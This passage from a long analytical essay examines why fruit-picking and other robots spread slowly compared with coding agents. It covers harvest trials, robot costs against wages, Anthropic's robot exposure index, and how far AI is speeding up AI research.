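Mistakes also do less harm in weeding than in picking. Two passes leave 4% of the weeds if the first kills 80% and the second kills 80% of those left. The number of farms using the newer machines is less certain. The USDA Economic Research Service tracked six digital technologies on crop farms, including autosteer and yield maps, but not weeding robots.

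### How well robots pick fruit

Machines have long shaken berries off bushes for jam and freezing, where bruises matter less. Picking for the fresh market is harder, because the machine has to pick only the ripe fruit without damaging it or the plant.

The strawberry figures below come from a review, *End-Effector Technologies for Fruit Harvesting Robots*. Most of the others come from trials described in *CLASP* (2026) for blueberries, *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) for apples, and *Edge-deployable greenhouse tomato cluster harvesting robot integrating YOLOv8n-BiFPN-WIoU and ROS-based autonomous control* for tomatoes. The bruising figure for apples comes from another review, *Damage–Safety Trade-Offs in the Transition of Apple Harvesting Methods*, which covers similar trials. Apples and tomatoes are firmer than berries, so they show what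 robots can do with easier fruit.

| Crop | Success rate | Seconds per fruit | Damaged fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | Up to 62.4% | Not given | Under 5% |
| Blueberries, in the field | 92% (23 of 25 attempts) | 1.9, with a person aligning the gripper | Not given |
| Apples, in orchards | 80.0% | 7.5 per arm | 2.4–4.9% bruised |
| Tomato clusters, in a greenhouse | 94.6% | Not given | 5.3% |

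In *A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint*, Sorour, Heshmat and colleagues (2025) cite a time of 1.2 seconds per strawberry for the fastest human pickers, who can keep this up for at most four hours. They calculate that a robot taking 6 seconds per strawberry would match that output of 12,000 strawberries by working 20 hours a day.

This comparison overstates how well the robot does against human pickers, who keep working after four hours, though more slowly. Existing robots also succeed only about 66% of the time on average, so a robot that made an attempt every 6 seconds would pick a strawberry about every 9 seconds.

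The blueberry gripper took several berries from a cluster at once, which helps explain its speed. It picked 32 berries a minute, 90% of them ripe, while a person picked 55, 98% of them ripe. The gripper therefore picked ripe berries at about 53% of the human rate. Someone positioned it by hand, so the complete robot would be slower.

A robot can fail at several points in a single pick. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting* (2026) reports 144 attempts to harvest greenhouse lettuces. The robot reached 136 of them, cut 124, kept hold of 111 and got 108 into the basket. Each step succeeded at least 89% of the time, but the robot harvested only 75% of the lettuces. It had learned to reach in simulation, and that skill carried over well to real lettuces. Most of the failures came afterwards, in cutting the plant and holding on to it.

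One strawberry robot uses a small camera to monitor its grip and try to recover from picking failures. *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots* (2026) reports that the robot detected about 90% of the cases in which it had grasped nothing or an unripe fruit. When a strawberry began to slip, a second attempt to snap it off worked 81% of the time. Each retry takes extra seconds, so a more reliable robot can still be too slow.

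Reports from working farms are mixed. FreshPlaza's *UK strawberry harvesting robots win research award* says that robots from the University of Essex are in use at two farms, including Wilkin & Sons in Tiptree. *Why Agricultural Robots Struggle to Pick Strawberries* (Dorn, October 2026) says that robots at Tiptree help protect the plants but still can't harvest as quickly as people. Both reports can be true, since a farm may use a slow robot to develop it.

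Companies can also fail even when their machines work. Abundant Robotics, a US start-up whose robot sucked apples off trees, picked fruit commercially in New Zealand in 2019 but closed in 2021.

### Why farm robots improve slowly

The harvest limits how often developers can test a new machine. *OrchardBench* (2026) points out that an orchard is available for only a few weeks a year, that every tree is different and that a robot's mistake can permanently damage the plant.

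Unlike a crop trial, each pick by a harvesting robot gives a result within seconds. At one attempt every 6 seconds, a robot could make 216,000 attempts in a 360-hour harvest. Developers can use these results to improve its software during the season, but if the gripper is unsuitable, they may have to build another one and wait for the next crop.

Kiwifruit robots have needed this kind of redesign. An early harvester approached the fruit from below and could hit a branch on the way up. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a second harvester that could reach above the branch. This harvester still knocked off neighbouring fruit, and some fruit was too small for it to hold.

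Developers can test farm robots more often by moving between climates. Fieldwork Robotics, which makes raspberry-picking robots, plans trials in Portugal and Australia as well as Britain, according to FreshPlaza's *Fieldwork Robotics secures £3 million to scale autonomous harvesting*. Australia's summer falls during the British winter, so the company could test a new design twice a year.

Simulation helps too, but plants bend, overlap and break in ways that are hard to model. *OrchardBench* simulates apple trees with moving branches, and a simple robot in the simulation picked only about an eighth of the fruit within reach. *CropCraft* (2025), which describes another farm simulator, still calls repeated tests in real conditions indispensable. It also cites simulations of the farm robot Oz that revealed software faults which would have been costly to find in a field.

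A robot that works well on one farm may work less well on another. The review of apple harvesting reports success rates of 82.4% in well-pruned young orchards and 65.2% in older ones. Light and weather also change during the day.

### Changing the crop to suit the machine

Farmers chose many fruit varieties and planting systems to suit human pickers, who can lift a leaf and feel whether a berry is ripe. Growers can make picking easier for machines by changing the plant. In the 1960s, plant breeders at the University of California developed a tomato that ripened all at once and was tough enough for a mechanical harvester. Within a few years, machines were picking nearly all of California's canning tomatoes.

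Growers can also change the field. Some apple growers train their trees into a flat "fruiting wall", where fewer apples hide behind branches. Strawberry growers can raise the plants to table height so the fruit hangs over the edge. Dyson has gone much further. *1,000-pound wheels and robots now farming Dyson strawberries* (Franco, 2025) describes its British glasshouse, which holds 1,225,000 strawberry plants and uses giant wheels and robots.

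These changes can matter as much as better AI, but they take time and money. An apple orchard may produce fruit for twenty years or more, so a grower who has just planted trees of the wrong shape has little reason to replant them. Fresh-market fruit also has to taste and look good, which limits how tough breeders can make it.

### What a short season costs

Suppose a picking machine costs $60,000 a year, including repairs, finance and the purchase price spread over its life. The hours below are also assumed.

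cost per hour = yearly cost / hours of use

A six-week harvest at 60 hours a week gives 360 hours of use, so the machine costs about $167 an hour. If it were used for 4,000 hours, it would cost $15 an hour. At 400 berries an hour, each berry would cost about 42 cents to pick in the first case and under 4 cents in the second.

The calculation slightly exaggerates the difference, because a machine that works more hours needs more repairs. But it shows why a robot that is profitable in a year-round glasshouse could lose money in a field. Taking the machine to three regions with harvests at different times would raise its use to 1,080 hours and cut the cost to about $56 an hour, excluding transport.

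Cows need milking every day, so a milking robot can work year-round. McFadden and Raff give a price of up to $200,000 and yearly maintenance of up to $25,000. Assuming the robot lasts ten years and works 20 hours a day, it costs about $6 an hour at those maximums. McFadden and Raff estimate that using such robots raises a dairy's net returns by 13%.

A grower can hire 110 seasonal workers for two months and stop paying them afterwards, but a fleet of robots large enough for the peak season costs nearly as much when idle as when working.

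### Whether distance from AI companies explains the delay

Amodei's argument about distance doesn't explain the differences between these farm tasks. Tractors, cows and strawberries are all far from the daily work of AI companies, yet autosteer was common on US corn farms years before coding agents existed. The sensing and handling each task requires explains the order of automation much better. Distance also can't explain why Danish farmers use milking robots so much more than American farmers do, since both can buy the same machines.

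Developers' distance from farming may still explain part of the delay in automating fruit picking. *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) tested four set-ups of general robot-learning methods, and one method adapted to fruit, on an imitation tree with artificial fruit. The general set-ups reached the chosen fruit in 76–84% of attempts but never picked it. The adapted method, which selects a fruit and marks the point to grasp, picked the fruit in 88% of attempts. If a modest adaptation can make that much difference, more attention from skilled developers should help. But the adapted robot took 21.5 seconds per fruit, and the test couldn't show whether it would bruise real fruit.

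The attention a crop gets also depends on how much money a machine could make. Fieldwork Robotics raised £3 million to move from testing its technology to commercial trials, far less than the billions that Anthropic earns, largely from a product that customers can use all year. The market for a raspberry robot is much smaller, and the short season and differences between farms shrink it further. Some of the distance that Amodei describes therefore probably results from these obstacles and is not a separate cause.

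If AI companies start working seriously on farm robots, growers can learn more about what has held automation back by watching where the robots spread. Rapid progress in open fields would suggest that the main obstacle was neglect by those companies. If the robots spread mainly through glasshouses, where plants are uniform and bear fruit all year, the seasons and differences between plants probably matter more.

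## What robots cost compared with workers

A robot often costs more than the worker it could replace, even if it runs all year. Once software works, it spreads faster because each extra copy costs little.

A trained coding model is a file, so running another copy takes only computing time, and programmers can use it from laptops they already own. A team that wants 1,000 coding agents for an hour can rent them for just that hour. Training is expensive, but the developer can spread the cost over all its customers. If a model cost $1 billion to train and did 10 billion tasks, training would add 10 cents to the cost of each task.

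Price seems to hold back the use of AI software less than limited ability does. In September 2025 Anthropic found that capability seemed to matter more than cost in how businesses used Claude through their own programs. But these businesses had already decided to pay, so the finding is weak evidence about businesses that the price deterred.

Each extra robot, in contrast, needs another body. Its cost to an employer is roughly

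yearly cost = purchase price / robot's life + installation / installation's life + upkeep + insurance

Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to buy and another $100,000 to install, including changes to the workplace. If the robot and the installation both last eight years, and upkeep and insurance come to $20,000 a year, the robot costs $45,000 a year. If it works at half a person's speed, the employer needs two robots, or has to run one for two shifts. Second Thoughts notes that the tiny touch sensors in robotic fingertips can't yet withstand heavy use. If the robot wears out after four years but the installation still lasts eight, the yearly cost rises to $57,500.

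Halving the purchase price would cut the annual cost by only $6,250, or 14%, so a robot can still be expensive to use even if its purchase price is low.

### Anthropic's robot exposure index

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (30 September 2026) is the most detailed recent estimate of what robots can do and at what cost. It defines a robot as any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, which includes self-driving cars. It covers about 19,000 tasks in some 900 US occupations, weighted by working time and employment. According to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*, Anthropic used Claude, among other things, to judge what robots can do.

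Each physical task gets a level from E0 to E3, depending on how far somebody has to adapt the surroundings to the robot. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) gives the shares for the two lowest levels, which leave 23.9% for the other two:

| Level | Where today's robots can do the task | Share of physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nowhere | 26.3% |
| E1 | Places built for the robot, such as assembly lines | 49.8% |
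| E2 | Fairly orderly places, such as warehouses | 23.9% together with E3 |
| E3 | Unpredictable places, such as public roads | 23.9% together with E2 |

Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time. Robots can do about three quarters of these tasks, or 34% of all working time, if the workplace is built for them. Otherwise, they can do only about 24% of physical tasks, or 11% of all working time.

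Anthropic combines the levels into a score from 0 to 3 for each occupation. Among occupations with at least 20,000 workers, taxi drivers score highest, at 2.2, followed by farm machinery operators. In March Anthropic had listed operating farm machinery as a task AI could not do, but that study was about language models. Nurses and general repair workers score low because robots can do little of their work even in highly controlled surroundings. Jobs with similar movements can also score differently. For example, a robot may work well in a warehouse arranged for it but struggle to fill a supermarket shelf.

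According to El Español, language models alone could do or speed up about half of all work, and adding robots raises this to 81%. In transport and logistics, the share rises from under 15% to about 90%.

The figure of three quarters probably overstates what an employer could buy and rely on. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, describe the index as rating whether robots "demonstrated today" can perform each task, and such robots may be too slow or unreliable for daily use. Claude may also have rated the robots too highly because the companies that publish the demonstrations are optimistic about them.

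Sartor and colleagues built a different index, which estimates what robots might do if their developers' hopes come true. They had a language model score how closely 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over rough ground, relate to 52 human abilities. They then weighted those abilities by their importance in each of 774 occupations. Hand sewers rank near the top, although cloth is still hard for robots to handle. Truck drivers also rank high, as they do under the other method. The researchers call the index an upper bound because it leaves out cost, regulation and the limits of current robots.

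### Why robots are seldom cheaper than people

Anthropic estimates that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, which is less than 1% of the work it thinks robots can do.

Packing by hand is one of the exceptions. A packing robot costs about $45,400 a year and a worker $49,000, so the robot saves $3,600, or 7%. 최 (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that robots can do 97% of the packer's work. If the employer has to pay a person $1,500 for the other 3%, the saving falls to $2,100.

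Robots cost between 3.8 and almost 6 times as much as human welders, cleaners and dishwashers. Robot cleaners are often slower than people and can do only some of the work. Robots can weld, but welders also move large parts, climb ladders and check quality. Automating all of this would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

This helps reconcile Anthropic's estimate with reports from factories. In The Week's *The robot revolution*, the head of a metalworking company in Ohio says his 13 robot arms, which employees supervise, do tricky aluminium welds two to six times faster than a person. The arms can therefore pay for themselves by doing just the welding, even if automating the welder's whole job would be far too expensive. Managers who want to cut costs should compare prices for single steps as well as whole jobs.

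Wages explain part of the difference between robots and software. The workers most exposed to robots earn an average of $22.88 an hour, compared with $52.97 for workers who are not exposed. A machine that works at a person's speed and costs $30 an hour would therefore be more expensive than the average worker in the first group but less expensive than the average worker in the second. Language models mostly do better-paid work, so they can be worth buying at a higher price.

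The 0.3% also leaves out most of the work robots have already taken over. Lists of job tasks describe what people do now, so a task that robots took over completely years ago will often have disappeared from the lists. The Week reports that factories in China have more than 2 million robots and Amazon has a million. These numbers don't contradict Anthropic's estimate, because many of those robots do work that is no longer part of anyone's job.

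Amazon can also spread the cost of designing and programming an installation over more robots than most employers can. If that work costs $1 million, it adds $1,000 per robot for a company that installs 1,000 of them and $100,000 per robot for one that installs ten. One new Amazon warehouse in Louisiana has about 1,000 robots, and the company can reuse much of the design elsewhere, while a small workshop may have to pay for its own.

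### How long it takes for robots to become cheaper

If a robot costs k times as much as a worker, and its cost falls by a share d each year while wages stay the same, then

years until the costs are equal = ln(k) / −ln(1 − d)

| Robot's cost today | Costs fall 3% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 times a worker's | 44 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 5 times | 53 years | 15 years | 7 years |
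| 6 times | 59 years | 17 years | 8 years |

How fast robot costs fall matters more than the size of today's gap. Wage growth of 1% a year after inflation would also cut the time needed to close the gap from 44 years to 33.

Anthropic projected that robots will take 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10% of job tasks, based on the historical decline in robot prices of about 3% a year. At that rate, a robot would cost 30% of what it does now after 40 years. The projection depends mainly on this trend continuing. If prices fell by 10% a year, they would reach the same level in under 12 years, and if they fell by 20% a year, it would take five and a half.

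Smaller price cuts would change little. 최 reports that a further 20% fall would make robots competitive for only 0.8% of working time. If prices fell 3% a year, that would take about seven years.

Robots' abilities have also improved slowly. According to Anthropic, robots have become able each year to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, the share of physical tasks that robots can't do would fall from 26% to about 12% in 40 years. Robots would then be able to do far more work than it would be profitable to give them.

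Over the past 50 years, jobs more exposed to robots have had larger falls in wages and employment than other jobs. This suggests that exposure does eventually affect workers, but factories also moved abroad during those decades, which may explain some of the difference.

### Whether prices could fall faster

Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. A common way to describe this is a learning curve, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. For solar panels that percentage has been roughly 20%. If it were also 20% for robots, then

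yearly fall in cost = 1 − (1 + g)^(−0.32)

where g is the yearly growth in the total number ever made. At 10% growth, costs fall by 3% a year, the same as the historical rate. For costs to fall by 10% a year, the total would have to grow by 39% a year, or double about every two years.

That would be difficult for ordinary factory robots, because so many already exist. If China added 300,000 a year to its 2 million (an assumed figure), the total would grow by 15% and costs would fall by about 4% a year. Chinese factories could still lower prices in other ways, such as through cheaper motors or stronger competition, but a large increase in output would not be enough by itself.

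New kinds of robots start from much smaller numbers. Going from 1,000 humanoids to a million takes ten doublings, which would cut the cost by 89% on the same assumption. Elon Musk says that Tesla will deliver a million of its Optimus robots a year by 2030. If it does, humanoids could become cheap long before Anthropic's 40 years have passed. But Musk has a financial interest in that forecast because Tesla sells the robots, and companies will buy a million only if the early, expensive ones are already useful.

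One humanoid robot is already cheap. The Week reports that the California company 1X was taking preorders for its household robot Neo at $20,000. If Neo is used for three years, that is under $7,000 a year, far less than the $45,400 for a packing robot. However, Neo still required a person to control it remotely, and an employer who has to pay for a full-time operator as well as a robot saves nothing.

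Installation also limits how much falling hardware prices can reduce the total cost of a robot. Sartor and colleagues cite research by Berger and Armstrong, which found that deployment cost and the time needed to fit a robot into a workplace are major barriers compared with the price of the hardware. In the earlier example, free hardware would cut the robot's yearly cost by only 28%, from $45,000 to $32,500.

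AI could help most with this part of the cost. Today an engineer may have to program a robot for each new product, while a general robot model might learn the job from a few demonstrations. The robot could also work in an ordinary room, which the employer wouldn't have to rebuild. Sartor and colleagues expect such models to reduce deployment costs, integration time and the skill needed to run a robot, if the models generalise as their developers hope. A projection based on past equipment prices can't include these savings, which is a good reason to treat 40 years as a slow case rather than the most likely one.

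More optimistic forecasts would require costs to fall much faster than they have in the past. Adam Dorr of the research firm RethinkX says that by the 2040s robots will be able to do almost everything "better and cheaper than a human". For a task on which robots now cost six times as much as people, costs would have to fall by about 12% a year, four times the historical rate, to reach parity by 2040. Installation and upkeep costs would have to fall that fast too, not just the price of the machines. Such a decline seems possible for warehouse work, where employers can buy thousands of similar robots, but much less likely for repairs in people's homes.

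### Safety rules and liability

A fast, heavy robot can injure someone, so factories usually put it behind a fence or fit sensors that stop it when a person comes near. These precautions take up space and slow the work. The employer also has to consider the safety of the whole installation, including the tool the robot holds. An arm that is safe moving cardboard boxes may not be safe holding a knife, so a robot that switches between many jobs may need more checks than one that repeats a single movement.

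Accidents also add to the cost:

expected yearly cost of accidents = chance of an accident in a year × cost of the accident

Suppose an accident would cost an employer $5 million. If the chance of one is one in 10,000 a year, the expected annual cost is $500. At one in 500, it is $10,000, almost three times what the packing robot saves. The robot saves money only if the chance is below about one in 1,400. This assumes that the $45,400 doesn't already cover such accidents and that a human packer would not cause them.

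Insurers have little accident data on new kinds of robots, so they may charge more at first or refuse to cover some uses. The first buyers would then pay more than later ones to insure the same machine.

How much the rules delay automation depends on how fast robot costs fall. A two-year approval process hardly matters if the robot will be too expensive for another 44 years. It matters much more if the robot will be cheap enough in six years, unless its maker seeks approval while the price is still falling.

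## Whether closeness to AI development speeds up coding

Amodei's first reason for expecting programming to change fastest was that it is close to the work of building AI. This closeness could help because AI developers can judge code themselves and try out their own tools every day, their employers save money when programming gets cheaper, and better coding may help build the next model. Each probably has some effect, but comparisons with other kinds of work suggest that it matters more that code is easy to check.

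### What developers gain from using their own tools

An engineer who builds a coding agent can give it a task and see within hours where it went wrong, without needing an expert to judge the code. The maker of a strawberry-picking robot needs a farm and a ripe crop to test it, and a grower who can explain which bruises matter to a supermarket.

Staff at AI companies use coding agents heavily. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of OpenAI researchers' spending on them. The median rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, which would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. Willison guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

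This use can show developers which tasks an agent still fails at. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded without corrections, so the figure depends on how accurately Claude judges its own work.

But customers provide the same kind of information. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, far more than it employs. The staff's advantage is probably greatest before a tool goes on sale, when nobody else can try it.

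Closeness also explains only part of the financial motive. A bank with thousands of programmers gains from cheaper code too, and AI companies may earn more by selling coding tools to such customers than they save on their own engineers. Some of the work AI does for its developers doesn't save salaries either. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done it.

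### How much of AI companies' work AI does

Anthropic has published several measures of how far it uses Claude to build AI:

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Counts easy and hard lines equally |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Measures quantity, not value |
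| Research staff's estimate of their own output | 4 times as much as without AI, in March 2026 | People estimate this badly |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Measures who does the work, not how fast it goes |

Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from impressive figures, but it also says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The 80% figure covers only code merged for production, so it is lower than Amodei's 90%, which included scripts and experiments.

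The fourfold estimate is the median answer of 130 staff, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate its work on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL4, called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the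 industry has no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude cut that time to zero, the work as a whole would get done only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), unless Claude also sped up the rest. Claude probably does speed up the rest, since AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work.

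OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI was again judging its own product, and its task data are less impressive than the name suggests. By October, agents were completing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Naam interprets OpenAI's data as showing that reliable performance is improving much more slowly than test scores, which is another reason for caution.

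The estimate that progress at Anthropic has about doubled comes from an outside organization, METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

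According to Globaia's summary, the assessment's benchmark trend uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. More staff and computing power can also speed up the trend, so even a confirmed doubling would not show how much of the gain came from AI.

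### Whether the gains sustain themselves

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models could speed it up further. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that he did not expect this to transform the world within days. He said some of these feedback loops depend on faster hardware, which takes a long time to produce.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong the feedback would have to be to sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In simplified form, their condition is

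r × u × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. A more efficient algorithm needs less computing power to train an equally capable model. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. The second quantity, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, c, describes how much the score rises as algorithms become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues put c at about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

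The product exceeds 1 only if u is above about 0.15, which means each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the current value by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) = 1.09). The feedback would then have a strength of about 0.6 (0.09 × 6.5), too weak to sustain itself.

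Feedback of that strength would still more than double the benefit of extra research effort. Suppose a company permanently raises its research effort by 10%, which eventually makes its algorithms 10% more efficient. The better models would add about another 6%, those gains would add 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. Each round would add less than the one before, so the feedback couldn't sustain itself, but an AI company could still progress much faster because of it.

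The 9% estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. It relies on Anthropic's staff survey, which probably exaggerates the gain and was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But an average over 16 points can understate a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the value is probably increasing. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists say the effect of better AI models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the model, and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

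An acceleration could also be brief if AI improves only some parts of the process, since by Amdahl's law the other parts would soon limit further progress.

Agents may also run out of easy improvements. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room the original program leaves for improvement.

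METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, left much less room for improvement. According to The Decoder, contestants had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% speedup. Six AI models that started from a highly optimised version made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent doing this kind of work to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers currently think AI finds only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements.

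### Why experiments limit the speed-up

Researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. A coding agent might write the experiment in minutes, but the chips take as long to run it as before. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate suggesting that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs.

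Coding agents also need chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A 100-fold increase means the share started at 1% or less, but the agents could now be taking a noticeable amount of computing power away from experiments.

How much this slows research depends on whether extra labour can replace experiments, for instance by choosing them more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour L and computing power for experiments E both start at 1 and matter equally, a common formula for research effort R is

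R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

At σ = 1, the formula becomes R = √(L × E). The table shows what happens if AI multiplies labour while computing power for experiments stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace experiments) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
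| 2 (easy to replace experiments) | 4.3 times | 30 times |

At σ = 0.5, research effort could never quite double, however many agents the company ran, while at σ = 2 it would keep growing rapidly. Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu tried to calculate it from how the relative prices of labour and computing power varied, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

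The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, asking managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either one, neither could easily replace the other.

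AI companies can also spend the revenue from better models on more chips. This would ease the shortage, but more slowly than software improvements would, because someone has to make the chips and build data centres.

### Comparing closeness with easy checking

Programming is both close to AI developers and easy to check, so it can't show which property matters more. Other kinds of work separate the two better:

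| Work | Close to AI developers | Easy to check | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes | Often | The best models can finish some week-long tasks |
| Mathematics problems | Partly | Yes, if the answer is exact | Near-perfect scores on a very hard test |
| Chips | Yes | Partly in simulation, but a real chip takes months | Much faster design, the same wait for the factory |
| Planning AI research | Yes | Rarely | People still choose most of the goals |
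| Picking soft fruit | No | Yes, for a single pick | Mostly trials |

Mathematics is the best evidence that a field can progress quickly without being central to AI products. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI whose answers a program can check. The best score on it rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

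The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that a revision corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the Tier 4 set shrank from 50 problems to 43. These changes can't account for most of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would have risen only to about 9% on the rest.

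Mathematics is an imperfect test, however, because AI developers are fairly close to it. Many of them studied it, and they have long used mathematics problems to train and compare models. They may have given mathematics this attention partly because its answers are easy to check.

Research planning is stronger evidence that closeness to AI development alone isn't enough to automate a task quickly. AI researchers plan research every day, know the subject as well as anyone and would gain a great deal from automating it. Yet Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals.

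Anthropic tested this judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions and preferred Mythos Preview's to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The best model of November 2025 scored 51%. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models are improving, but the 64% is mostly evidence that they can improve on researchers' mistakes.

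Claude did much better on AI research with a clear score. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 total hours, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

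OpenAI's success rates also varied widely between tasks that are all close to its business, such as monitoring training and writing the code that runs finished models. Closeness can't explain that variation, but task difficulty might.

Fruit picking shows that quick checking isn't enough either, since it takes only seconds to check whether a robot has picked a berry. There are only five cases, and they differ in many other ways, so nobody can calculate how much each property contributes.

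A better test would compare software that has equally good automatic checks but differs in how closely it relates to AI development, such as a machine learning library and a shipping firm's accounting system. The available evidence is less precise. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about one billion commits, or saved changes to code, in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Most of these probably come from outside AI companies, which suggests the increase is widespread, but the count doesn't show what the software does or whether it is useful.

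### Other reasons why programming came first

Public code gave models a large advantage in coding before developers trained them on tests. But courts and medical journals have also published enormous amounts of text, and AI has automated less of law and medicine. Code is unusual because programmers often publish tests with it, so public code is valuable partly because it is easy to check.

High wages make programming more profitable to automate, but they explain why people adopt AI for coding better than why AI is able to code. After accounting for Claude's success rates, Anthropic found that Claude could do large parts of the work of both database architects and data entry keyers, although data entry pays far less. Surgeons earn more than most programmers, but nobody has automated their work to a similar degree.

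Programmers can also adopt tools more freely than many other workers. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, though this leaves out programmers who never tried it or stopped using it. Easy adoption helps explain how quickly programmers began to use AI, but not why the models were good enough to be worth using.

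## Whether automated coding will speed up physical work

Robots run on software, so cheaper programming should help to automate physical work. The effect might be modest if it only shortens the development of each new robot, but it could be enormous if AI leads to robots that build more robots. Some economists expect even very capable AI to raise output slowly, because production needs many inputs and software is only one of them.

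### How coding agents can help robot developers

Much of a robot developer's work is ordinary programming. For example, developers write simulators, and a coding agent could automatically add new scenes and vary them. Carmakers already simulate whole factories. Third Way's *Are robots the new chatbots* lists GM, Hyundai and Mercedes-Benz among the companies that use Nvidia's Omniverse software to find improvements to their plants.

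Developers also write the reward that scores a robot's attempts during training. The hammering experiment described earlier showed how much the choice of reward matters. A coding agent could write a hundred rewards and test each one in simulation. This part of robotics therefore has a closed feedback loop, even though the robot's job is physical.

Leet and colleagues had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, operate a robot. This suggests that progress in general-purpose models, which developers train heavily on code, can carry over to robots. But GPT-6 Astra was still too slow and expensive to make physical work cheaper.

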